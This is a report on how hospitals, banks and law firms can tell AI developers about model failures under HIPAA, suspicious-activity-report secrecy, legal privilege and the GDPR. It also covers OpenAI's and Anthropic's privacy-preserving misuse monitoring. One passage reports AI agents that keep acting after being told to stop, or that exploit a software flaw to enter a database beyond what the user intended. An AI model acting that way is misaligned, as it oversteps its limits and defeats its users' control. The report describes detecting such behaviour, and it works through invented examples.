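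By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. So even at its strictest, the rule gave the engineers who improve the model no general access to customers' text.

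Regulated customers objected anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health-care organisations and law firms were unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European data protection law. That is probably too strong, at least for US hospitals, since Anthropic's HIPAA contract covers Fable 5 with standard retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR. Many organisations had also promised their clients that no outside company would store their data, so even lawful retention could break that promise.

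Anthropic had expected the objections. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and saw a real risk to its business if competitors did not follow suit.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would detect patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). In early September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. The 30-day rule remains the default for these models, but many of the organisations that objected to it can now avoid it.

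Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included every US bank regulators class as globally systemically important. These customers had enough bargaining power to change a leading developer's policy in under three months, and they used it to keep their data further from the developer. That is consistent with their duty of confidentiality, but it removes one place where a developer might have looked for errors.

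### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP is meant to address a limitation of older ZDR safeguards, which assess each interaction separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Each conversation might look like research, but together they may suggest an attack.

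In the ZDR version of PSP, prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyze related interactions together and raise an alert if they find signs of serious misuse. The customer receives the full alert. According to a diagram in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity. They can use these to decide whether to restrict the account, but they cannot open the conversation. The customer can choose to send them more, for example to appeal a restriction.

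Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers when OpenAI previewed the system, The Next Web reported, and Abridge, which makes an AI scribe for doctors, was among the companies that helped shape it. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. Its API documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

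The documentation also allows OpenAI to tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for ZDR. OpenAI would then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law required it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it.

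### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS also moves stored conversations to the customer's side. Under the arrangement that preserves ZDR, a bank keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypts them with its own keys, and decides who has access. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons development or stolen credentials. One participating bank said in a statement published in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

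When the system finds something suspicious, it creates a file called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can retrieve the file from its own storage or through an API (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The people judging the case therefore already have permission to see it, which matters when the transcript contains privileged legal material or a patient's history.

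EFS has been in public beta for eligible customers since 23 November 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the entire data flow stays in its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

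### Misuse and wrong answers

PSP and EFS look for misuse, which does not include wrong answers to legitimate questions. In the weekly-dose example, the doctor did nothing suspicious, and the model's answer contains nothing that these systems check for. Neither company's announcement mentions detecting factual mistakes, missing information or badly drafted clauses. A bank could run EFS perfectly for a year without sending Anthropic any information about how often Claude misread the bank's contracts.

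AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a partial exception. OpenAI wants PSP to catch an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. Pogorelec writes that EFS can identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to enter a database. In such cases the user is innocent and the model may be at fault, so an alert is a report of model failure. Similar alerts from several banks could reveal a systemic weakness in how the model handles instructions. But such alerts cover only failures that look like security problems.

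The difference is partly because wrong answers are harder to detect than attacks. An attack often leaves evidence in the requests themselves, whereas detecting a wrong answer may require outside information. In the weekly-dose example, a program could find the contradiction by comparing "once a week" in the transcript with "daily" in the draft. If the speech recogniser had left out "once a week", the two texts would not contradict each other and the program would find nothing. The doctor's correction would not help either, because it normally stays in the hospital's record system and does not pass through the model's API.

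### Could the same design carry reports of errors?

Developers could probably learn about some errors without receiving confidential text, although this is an inference from how the systems work and neither company's announcement proposes it. The useful parts already exist. The text stays with the customer, a program reads it there, the customer's staff check what the program finds, and a short message without confidential content goes to the developer. For the weekly-dose error, the message might contain the model version, the category "wrong medication frequency" and the severity.

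Such a message could also include a good denominator for the error rate. A program that reads all the traffic could count the notes that mention a weekly drug, a number the developer cannot work out from usage statistics. Forty hospitals could then report about 80 errors in 80,000 relevant notes without sending any of the notes.

False alarms would be the main practical problem. Suppose the program caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct notes. Each hospital would get about 22 flags a year from its 2,000 notes, about two of them real. A pharmacist could check those in an afternoon. Without that check, the developer would receive about 870 alerts from the forty hospitals, only 72 of them real, and could easily conclude that the program was unreliable. EFS introduced the review by the customer's staff to protect confidentiality, but it would be just as necessary for accuracy.

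The workload would grow quickly if the program checked every note for every kind of mistake. A few narrow checks would keep it manageable but would catch only mistakes somebody had already thought of.

An engineer could not tell from even a confirmed alert why the model wrote "daily". The hospital would still have to supply the transcript or a made-up equivalent, which it could do only while it had the original.

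Customers would also have to agree to the new purpose. They accepted automated reading of their conversations to prevent serious misuse, and some might not want a developer to collect statistics on mistakes made on their behalf. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not use the information in EFS to train models or classifiers. An engineer who learned that the model was getting weekly doses wrong could still write new test cases and try to fix the fault, but could not train the model on the hospitals' notes without their permission.

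## What may a hospital tell a developer about a failure?

HIPAA restricts only information that identifies a patient. A hospital can therefore give a developer most of a useful failure report by replacing the real consultation with a made-up one. The law becomes an obstacle when the made-up consultation does not reproduce the error and an engineer needs the real transcript.

The simplest route is to ask the patient. If the patient signs an authorisation, the hospital may send the transcript to anyone named on it. A hospital that knows of two cases a year could manage the requests, but it would have to tell each patient about the mistake, and some would refuse. The other routes do not depend on the patient's permission.

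### Reports under the hospital's own contracts

A hospital may disclose PHI for its own "health care operations" without asking the patient. This rule last changed in 2013, according to *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The definition of "health care operations", reproduced in the law firm Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers quality improvement and patient safety work, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting study. An inquiry into why a scribe wrote "daily" at one hospital easily fits this definition.

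Under HIPAA, an outside company that handles protected health information (PHI) for a hospital is a business associate. *Business Associates*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists quality assurance and data analysis among the tasks a business associate may perform. The hospital can therefore send a faulty transcript to its scribe vendor and ask for the cause. The vendor can involve the developer if the developer has accepted HIPAA terms as the vendor's subcontractor.

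Some developers will not have signed a HIPAA contract. When a scribe uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic never handles the notes and so doesn't need a HIPAA contract for them. But without one, it has no contract under which it could receive the one transcript it needs after a failure.

A hospital may share PHI with a business associate only to get help with the hospital's own functions or to meet the associate's needs for its own "proper management and administration". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), their contract generally may not authorise a use that would break the privacy rule if the hospital did it. Holland & Hart, a law firm, concludes that business associates mostly cannot use PHI for their own product development without the patient's written authorisation.

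Repairing a model serves both purposes. If an engineer investigates at the hospital's request and the scribe stops writing "daily", the hospital gets a working product and 39 other hospitals benefit from the same correction. It would be odd if their benefit made the investigation unlawful. Adding the transcript to a permanent training set is much harder to defend, because the developer could probably fix the hospital's problem without doing so. Keeping the transcript to test future versions is easier to defend than training on it but harder than the repair, and a careful hospital would specify in the contract whether the developer may do it.

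The contract can also let the vendor de-identify failure cases. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* treats de-identification as a use of PHI, so a business associate needs the hospital's permission for it. The vendor may then use the de-identified data for any purpose that other laws allow. For example, it could send a de-identified transcript to a developer that has no HIPAA contract.

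Hospitals have less freedom to exchange cases with one another. Unless they are in a formal joint arrangement, one hospital may disclose PHI for another's quality work only if both have, or once had, a relationship with the patient. The forty hospitals in the weekly-dose example mostly treat different people, so they could not simply pool their transcripts. But HHS recognises "data aggregation" as a service in which a business associate combines several hospitals' PHI to analyse their operations. A vendor that served all forty could assemble the 80 cases if every contract allowed it.

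### How much of the transcript the hospital may send

The hospital may send only the minimum patient information necessary for the purpose, unless the patient has authorised the disclosure. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a compliance publisher's copy of the rule, lists the few other exceptions, such as disclosures for treatment or those required by law.

In the weekly-dose example, the hospital should clearly remove the patient's name, address and record number. The rest is harder to judge because nobody yet knows what triggers the error. If the model loses track of the dose only in long conversations, cutting a seemingly irrelevant digression about the patient's family may make the error disappear. A hospital that can run the same model could cut passages, retest the transcript after each cut and send the shortest version that still produces the error.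 Other hospitals would have to guess what to cut or ask the vendor to trim the transcript.

### The exception for makers of regulated products

HIPAA gives hospitals more freedom with products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as drugs and medical devices. A hospital may disclose PHI to a company under the FDA's jurisdiction that is responsible for such a product, if the purpose relates to the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. It needs neither the patient's authorisation nor a business associate contract. The purposes listed in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* include collecting reports of adverse events and defects, recalling or repairing products, and monitoring them after they go on sale.

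HHS adopted this wording in 2002, and it was still in force in August 2026. An earlier version covered defect reports only if they went to companies "required or directed" to pass them to the FDA. Hospitals could not know which companies those were, and many people feared that hospitals would stop reporting. HHS explained in the Federal Register (2002) that this mattered because the FDA received most of its information about product problems through voluntary reports from health-care providers to manufacturers.

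Critics thought the new wording was too broad and warned that companies would use it to get PHI for marketing. HHS replied that each disclosure must also serve public health. For example, a hospital may report defective packaging, but may not send the manufacturer a list of patients who would prefer a different flavour of cough syrup.

The hospital only has to suspect a link between the product and the problem, according to separate guidance from HHS (2002), because waiting for certainty would deprive the FDA and manufacturers of useful reports. This suits AI failures, whose cause is often unclear at first.

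The developer of a general model may not qualify for this exception. If a scribe is not a medical device, no company is responsible for it as an FDA-regulated product. In *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the law as of April 2019, McNair and Price (2022) class software for physicians' documentation as "operations" AI, separate from the clinical AI that the FDA examines most closely. They also explain that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The same model could therefore be part of a medical device in one product and not be regulated by the FDA in another.

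Even when the product is a device, the company responsible for it is most obviously the manufacturer. HHS suggested in 2002 that hospitals identify the responsible company from the product's label, which works for a drug but may not show whose model is inside software. The model's developer could argue that it shares responsibility, because US law counts a component of a device as a device. But HHS declined commenters' request to protect hospitals that report to the wrong company in good faith, so a hospital has little reason to risk reporting to the developer when it can safely report to the manufacturer.

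The manufacturer may then be able to pass the report on. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their business associates, but not a manufacturer that receives PHI only under this exception. Opponents of the 2002 change complained about this. HIPAA would not stop that manufacturer from showing the transcript to the model's developer, although state privacy laws or its contracts might. The maker of a cloud-based AI device will often be the hospital's business associate as well, and would have to track which copy it received in which role.

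A hospital can easily send a report with identifiable patient information to a device maker, but the report can reach a general developer only through a contract or another company. This difference depends on the product's regulatory status, not on how dangerous the failure is. Congress or a state could remove the difference without amending HIPAA, which lets a hospital disclose PHI whenever another law requires it to.

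A developer without a contract or a regulated product can still study real cases through research. A hospital may release PHI for a study without patients' authorisation if an ethics or privacy board approves a waiver. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the PHI or the waiver. Before approval, a researcher may read records to plan the study, provided no PHI leaves the hospital. This procedure suits a study of weekly doses at forty hospitals, but it is too cumbersome for reporting a single bad note.

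### Privileged reports to patient safety organisations

Hospitals also have to consider lawsuits, because a frank analysis of an error can become evidence against them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses this by protecting reports to a patient safety organisation (PSO). A PSO is a public or private body, listed by HHS, whose main activity is improving the safety and quality of care. Under eCFR's *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), it cannot be a health insurer and must have contracts with at least two health-care providers in each two-year period.

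A hospital does not need patients' permission to send protected health information to a patient safety organization (PSO), because the statute treats PSOs as business associates and their safety work as part of the hospital's own operations (GovInfo).

The protected material, called patient safety work product, includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it, as well as the PSO's own analyses. Protection begins when the hospital documents the material, with the date, in the system it uses to collect information for the PSO. With narrow exceptions, nobody can then obtain it by subpoena or use it as evidence in court. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital keeps separately, such as a scribe's ordinary logs.

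Suppose a hospital investigates the weekly-dose error for its PSO. Its analysts run a made-up consultation 200 times, find 14 errors and write up the result. The write-up contains no PHI and is what an engineer would want, but the hospital may not email it to the developer unless an exception applies. If someone sends it anyway, the copy remains privileged and confidential. The rules allow five main ways to disclose work product.

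| Route | Possible recipients | Main condition | Could a general developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Anyone | Every provider whom the report identifies agrees in writing | Yes |
| Contractor | A company that the hospital or PSO hires for safety work | The company may pass the material only to whoever hired it | Yes, if hired directly |
| Non-identifiable report | Anyone | The report does not identify patients, providers or the person who reported | Yes, but the released material loses its protection |
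| FDA-regulated product | The FDA, companies that must report to it, and their contractors | The purpose is to evaluate the product's quality, safety or effectiveness | Usually only as a contractor |
| Exchange through a PSO | Other PSOs, and providers that report to the same PSO | The PSO removes direct identifiers | Unclear |

"Provider" includes individual doctors and pharmacists as well as the hospital, so the first route may require several signatures. If the report contains PHI, the disclosure must also comply with HIPAA, as HHS noted in the Federal Register (2008).

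The FDA route is narrower than its HIPAA counterpart. It covers companies that are "required to report" to the FDA. HHS dropped a similar condition from HIPAA in 2002 because hospitals could not tell who met it. But the FDA route also covers contractors, so a device maker that hired the model's developer to help investigate could share a privileged report with the developer.

A provision in the 2016 Cures Act makes the last route unclear. The act treats a "health information technology developer" as a provider for reporting and safety activities that concern health information technology, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A scribe vendor could therefore probably report its own failures to a PSO under privilege, and perhaps receive other members' reports. But a company that trains general-purpose models may not count as such a developer.

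A hospital can avoid the restriction by preparing a second report outside the PSO system. The statute does not prevent anyone from analysing the same issue again, and the original records remain available. Hospital staff could, for example, rerun the 200 tests from the original transcript and send those results to the developer. The hospital can also withdraw material from the system before it reaches the PSO, if it documents the withdrawal.

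The second report would have no privilege, however. If a patient had taken methotrexate daily and been injured, the patient's lawyer could demand the report, and it might show what the hospital knew and when. The law encourages hospitals to write down what went wrong, but it also gives their lawyers good reason to prefer the report that stays with the PSO over telling the company that could fix the problem.

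In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to tell vendors about adverse events and continuing errors, and to send "blinded" reports, which conceal the hospital's identity, to an independent body such as a patient safety organization (PSO). The guidance is voluntary and does not change the rules on privilege.

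Blinding makes it safer for hospitals to report, but it removes details that an engineer needs. Under the standard method for making work product non-identifiable, the hospital or PSO deletes all of the incident's date except the year, so the developer could not match the error to a fault in its servers. An expert can approve a more detailed version if the risk of identification is very small. The hospital or PSO may also attach a code that lets it trace the report back to its source. A developer could then send questions through the PSO without learning which hospital was involved.

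### The position in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has different rules but a similar result. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. With an AI scribe, the hospital is usually the controller and the vendor a processor. A developer that receives the notes is normally a further processor, which the hospital must have authorised.

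The hospital can instruct these companies to investigate a failure in the service they provide. But if a developer decides to use the transcript to improve its model for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself. The hospital's disclosure and the developer's use then each need a legal basis and, because the transcript contains health data, one of the GDPR's exceptions to its ban on processing such data. A company's "legitimate interests" can serve as the legal basis but not as the exception.

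The patient's explicit consent would be one such exception. Another covers public health, including high standards of quality and safety in health care and medical devices, but it applies only where EU or national law provides for the processing. A device manufacturer can cite its safety duties under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. The developer of a general model would need another law, which may not exist. National rules on medical secrecy can restrict the hospital further, as can the GDPR's limits on sending data to countries such as the United States.

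The GDPR also applies to the manufacturer or developer that receives the data, whereas HIPAA often does not apply beyond the hospital and its business associates. The GDPR may still cover the transcript after a code replaces the patient's name.

The newer European Health Data Space Regulation came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029, when companies will be able to apply for access to health records for purposes that include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. They will work in a secure environment and will not be able to take personal data out. A developer might use this access to test how its model handles drugs taken weekly across thousands of records, but the regulation will not help a hospital send the developer one bad note.

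### The weekly-dose error in three products

Suppose the scribe also recommends doses and the FDA regulates it as a device. When the pharmacist queries the prescription, the hospital can remove the patient's name and send the relevant part of the transcript to the manufacturer the same day, before anyone knows the cause. If all forty hospitals did this, the manufacturer could compare up to 80 real cases and look for a common trigger. In the EU, the manufacturer's legal duties would support a similar disclosure. The model's developer would still depend on the manufacturer to share the cases or explain the fault.

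If the scribe only drafts notes and is not a device, the hospital has to rely on its contract with the vendor. The vendor can investigate on the hospital's behalf and may be able to combine cases from other hospitals. But if the vendor reaches the model through a cloud host, it may have no HIPAA contract with the developer, and could then send only a made-up or de-identified case. An EU hospital could also instruct its vendor to investigate, but would need a further legal ground for the developer to use the transcript for its own purposes. The engineer therefore has less to work with than if the scribe were a device, although the danger to a patient who takes methotrexate every day is the same.

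In the third version, the doctor pastes the transcript into a general chatbot and asks for a note. If the hospital has its own HIPAA contract with the developer, there is no vendor between them, and the developer can receive the case as a business associate. The hospital and developer would still need to agree on a channel that accepts PHI.

If the doctor used a personal account, no such contract exists, and pasting in the transcript probably violated HIPAA. Reporting the error would mean admitting to that violation, so the doctor has a strong reason to correct the note and say nothing. The hospital could lawfully send the developer a made-up case, but it would first have to hear about the problem. HIPAA does not restrict what people do with their own records, so a patient who asked the same chatbot to summarise the same consultation could send the developer the whole transcript.

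## What may a bank or a law firm tell a developer about a failure?

A bank can often send a developer a real customer's transactions, but a law firm can send very little from a real matter unless its client agrees. For both, the correct answer may be the hardest part of a failure report to share. A bank may have recorded that answer in a report to the government and be barred from revealing that the report exists. A law firm may have recorded it in advice to a client.

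### Customer privacy at banks

Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the main US privacy law for financial institutions, a bank may generally give a customer's personal information to an outside company once it has told the customer and offered a chance to opt out. This is more permissive than HIPAA, under which a hospital needs the patient's authorisation unless an exception applies. The Act protects only people who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes. It doesn't cover a company's account, though the bank's contract and state law will usually require confidentiality.

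Some disclosures don't require an opt-out. A bank may share information to prevent fraud, or with a company that processes transactions or services accounts on its behalf. It may also share it with other service providers if it has told customers about this and the contract limits the provider to the task. The recipient may use the information only for the purpose that justified sharing it.

If a model that screens card payments misses a series of frauds, the bank could probably send those payments to the developer under the fraud exception. That exception is not expressly limited to fraud against the bank that shares the data, so the developer could reasonably argue for using the payments to improve a screening model that other banks also use. The developer would have no such argument for training a general chatbot on them. If a chatbot misquoted a mortgage rate, the bank would have to rely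 on the exceptions for service providers, which fit an investigation on the bank's behalf much better than a general improvement to the model.

The Act's privacy regulation also excludes information that does not identify a customer, such as totals, or records without names, addresses and account numbers.

### Suspicious activity reports

A much stricter rule applies to reports of suspected crime. US banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve money laundering or certain other violations. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* prohibits a bank and its employees and agents from disclosing a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. The secrecy keeps suspects from learning that they are under suspicion and protects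 the people who file.

Banks must also not disclose that they did not file a SAR. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) gives the example of a bank that has filed a SAR on company A but not on companies B and C. If the bank handed over files in a court case showing its decisions on B and C, its refusal to do the same for A would reveal the SAR on A.

The facts behind a SAR are not secret under this rule. FinCEN wrote in 2010 that banks may disclose them "for any purpose", as long as the disclosure doesn't reveal the SAR or alert anyone involved. Other privacy laws still apply. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) lists transaction records and alerts from monitoring systems among the information that banks may typically share with one another.

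In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators confirmed that banks may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction with customers and other third parties. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) says they may do so even if a knowledgeable person could guess from those facts that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. The statement clarified the law without changing it, and the same principle extends to what a bank may tell a developer.

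A bank has to be more careful with its own analysis. The 2025 guidance permits it to share analytic material that does not bear on the decision to file a SAR, such as material that gives no opinion on whether the activity is suspicious. Courts ask whether a document suggests, even indirectly, that the bank did or did not file one (Presnell on Privileges, *SAR Privilege Restricts Banking Expert's Testimony, Requires Explanatory Jury Instruction*, 2025).

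### A wrongly cleared alert

In this invented example, a bank's monitoring software raises 20,000 alerts a year about possible money laundering. A language model reads each alert with the account history and closes 18,000 of them as harmless. One alert concerns a shop owner who deposited between $9,000 and $9,800 in cash at each of four branches over two days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals sometimes split their deposits to stay below that limit, which is called structuring. The model closes the alert, and its explanation wrongly describes the four deposits as a single deposit of shop takings. Two months later a reviewer finds the mistake, and the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR).

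The suspicious activity report (SAR) is the bank's best evidence that the model was wrong, but the bank cannot mention it to the developer. It also cannot safely send the reviewer's memo, because the memo calls the deposits suspicious. A list of alerts would also reveal the existence of SARs if the bank included only alerts that had led to one and the developer knew this.

The bank could instead report a factual error. The model wrote that there was one deposit, but the transaction log shows four. The model's statement is wrong whatever the bank decided about the customer. The bank can also send the log, because FinCEN lists a cash log with a clear pattern of structured deposits as an example of material that does not by itself reveal a SAR. It should still remove the customer's name and account number, which an engineer doesn't need.

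A failure of judgement is harder to report. Suppose the model had counted four deposits and still called them harmless. The correct answer would be the bank's opinion that the deposits were suspicious, which it should not share about a real customer. But the bank could invent a customer with the same pattern of deposits. No SAR exists for an invented customer, so the bank could tell the developer that the model should have escalated the alert. Alerts consist largely of dates and amounts, so they are probably easier to imitate than a medical consultation, unless the error depends on years of account history.

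The bank could also report a failure rate. If reviewers rechecked a random 900 of the 18,000 closed alerts and found nine that needed a human investigation, the bank could estimate about 180 such mistakes a year, although the true number could plausibly be between 80 and 340. An investigation may end without a SAR, so reporting the nine alerts would not reveal that the bank filed nine SARs. The bank could probably share these figures, because FinCEN distinguishes abstract statistics from information that could tip off a customer.

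Some banks might argue that the developer is their agent and may therefore see SAR information. In 2010, commenters asked FinCEN about agents such as IT contractors. FinCEN reminded institutions to protect SARs through "reasonable controls or agreements" with their agents, and said it was considering further guidance. FinCEN's response gives some support to sharing SAR information with a supplier that helps the bank prepare SARs, but much less to sharing it with a developer that the bank reaches only through a vendor and a cloud host.

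The bank's lawyers might also hesitate because a failure report to the developer could create a written record that the bank filed a SAR late. A bank normally has 30 days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one. If the original alert counts as detection, the model's mistake made the filing late.

### Findings by bank examiners

A government examiner may notice a model's failure before the bank does. Examiners' findings are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator even when the bank has a copy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, allows a bank to share such findings with a consultant whose written contract accepts the OCC's restrictions on releasing them. The Federal Reserve has a similar exception for service providers. A developer that has no contract with the bank would not qualify for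 either exception.

The bank's ordinary business records do not become secret when an examiner looks at them. If an examiner pointed out the four deposits, the bank could check its own log and report the model's error without mentioning the examination.

### What regulators expect of banks and their suppliers

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the US guidance on model risk that had been in use since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, encourages banks to learn how a supplier's model works, what data went into it and how well it performs, and to monitor whether it stays accurate. It accepts that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods. It notes that users' feedback can improve later development, but its section on suppliers does not advise banks to report faults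 to them.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to govern such systems. It therefore doesn't cover the language model in the invented case, though it would cover an older statistical model that did the same job. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Even for the models it covers, the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

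Regulators may yet fill this gap. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, though such a request imposes no new rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and later that month state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026)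 reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. More scrutiny may lead banks to keep better records of failures, but those records would go to examiners, not developers.

Separate guidance from June 2023 covers suppliers of all kinds. It was still the reference point in May 2026, when four trade groups published recommendations in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The guidance advises banks to negotiate for performance information, audit rights and prompt notice of problems such as security breaches. Most of this information goes from the supplier to the bank. A bank is free to add a channel for reporting back to the supplier to its contract, but if it buys the model through a vendor, that channel will reach only the vendor, not the model's developer. EU banks must also report major technology incidents, but to their regulators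 rather than to developers.

### Lawyers' duty of confidentiality

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which the states adopt with variations. Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to the representation of a client unless the client gives informed consent, permission is implicit in the work, or a listed exception applies. The rule can cover even the fact that a client has hired the firm, or information already in a public record.

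The exceptions include preventing death or serious injury, preventing certain frauds by a client, and obeying a court order. None of them concerns faulty products. A lawyer could perhaps rely on the first if a model's error put someone's life at risk, but a misread contract would very rarely do that.

An official comment on the rule allows lawyers to discuss a hypothetical case if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. A law firm can therefore send a developer a made-up example without asking its client, if it disguises the matter well enough.

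In July 2024, the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Some AI tools learn from what users enter and might later reveal one client's information to someone else. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, a lawyer must explain the specific risks and get the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

The opinion is about using AI tools, but its reasoning also applies to failure reports. If a developer wants to add a client's contract to its training data, the firm should get informed consent first. If a vendor only investigates why its summary for that client was wrong, the firm can argue that the work implies the client's permission. Hospitals have to make a similar distinction between repairing a product and training a model.

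### Privilege and the Heppner ruling

Rule 1.6 governs what a lawyer may choose to reveal, while attorney-client privilege governs what a court can force the lawyer or client to reveal. The privilege protects confidential communications between them for the purpose of legal advice, and disclosing those communications to an outsider generally waives it. A related doctrine protects "work product", or material prepared for litigation. This protection is harder to lose, because disclosure usually waives it only if it gives the material to an opponent or makes that substantially more likely.

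In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered whether a defendant's conversations with Claude had either protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

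Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that prosecutors could read the documents recording Heppner's conversations with Claude, and gave his reasons a week later. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy for those users allowed it to train on their inputs and disclose data to third parties. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but decided against him because he had acted on his own initiative. The documents were not work product because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested them.

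A footnote in the ruling is most relevant to failure reports. Heppner's lawyers said he had typed some information they had given him into Claude. Rakoff answered that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege when he typed it into Claude, because telling an AI company has the same effect as telling any other outsider.

Some uses of AI may still be privileged after the ruling. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied ordinary principles. He suggested that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he left open how the rules apply to lawyers' own use, to nonpublic tools, and to providers with other privacy policies. Law firms usually use AI in those circumstances, under business terms that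 typically rule out training on their data by default. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California had already treated prompts that lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT as work product.

Other courts may not follow Rakoff, whose decision does not bind them. A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion about a litigant who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* identifies that case as *Warner v. Gilbarco* and dates it to the same day as *Heppner*. The outcomes conflict less than they appear to, because people who represent themselves do their own legal work, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's ruling flawed and argues that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide.

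None of these cases involved a failure report, but such a report probably has a weaker claim to privilege than the original use of the model. When a lawyer uses a model to prepare advice, the developer's service helps the client get that advice, as a translator might, but an engineer who later studies the prompt to improve the product is not helping the client.

Other people's lawsuits can also affect a developer's copy of a document. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In January 2026, in a passage Rakoff quoted, the same court found that users had no substantial privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily disclosed to the company. A law firm that sends a developer a client's document should therefore ask how long the developer will keep it.

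### Protective orders

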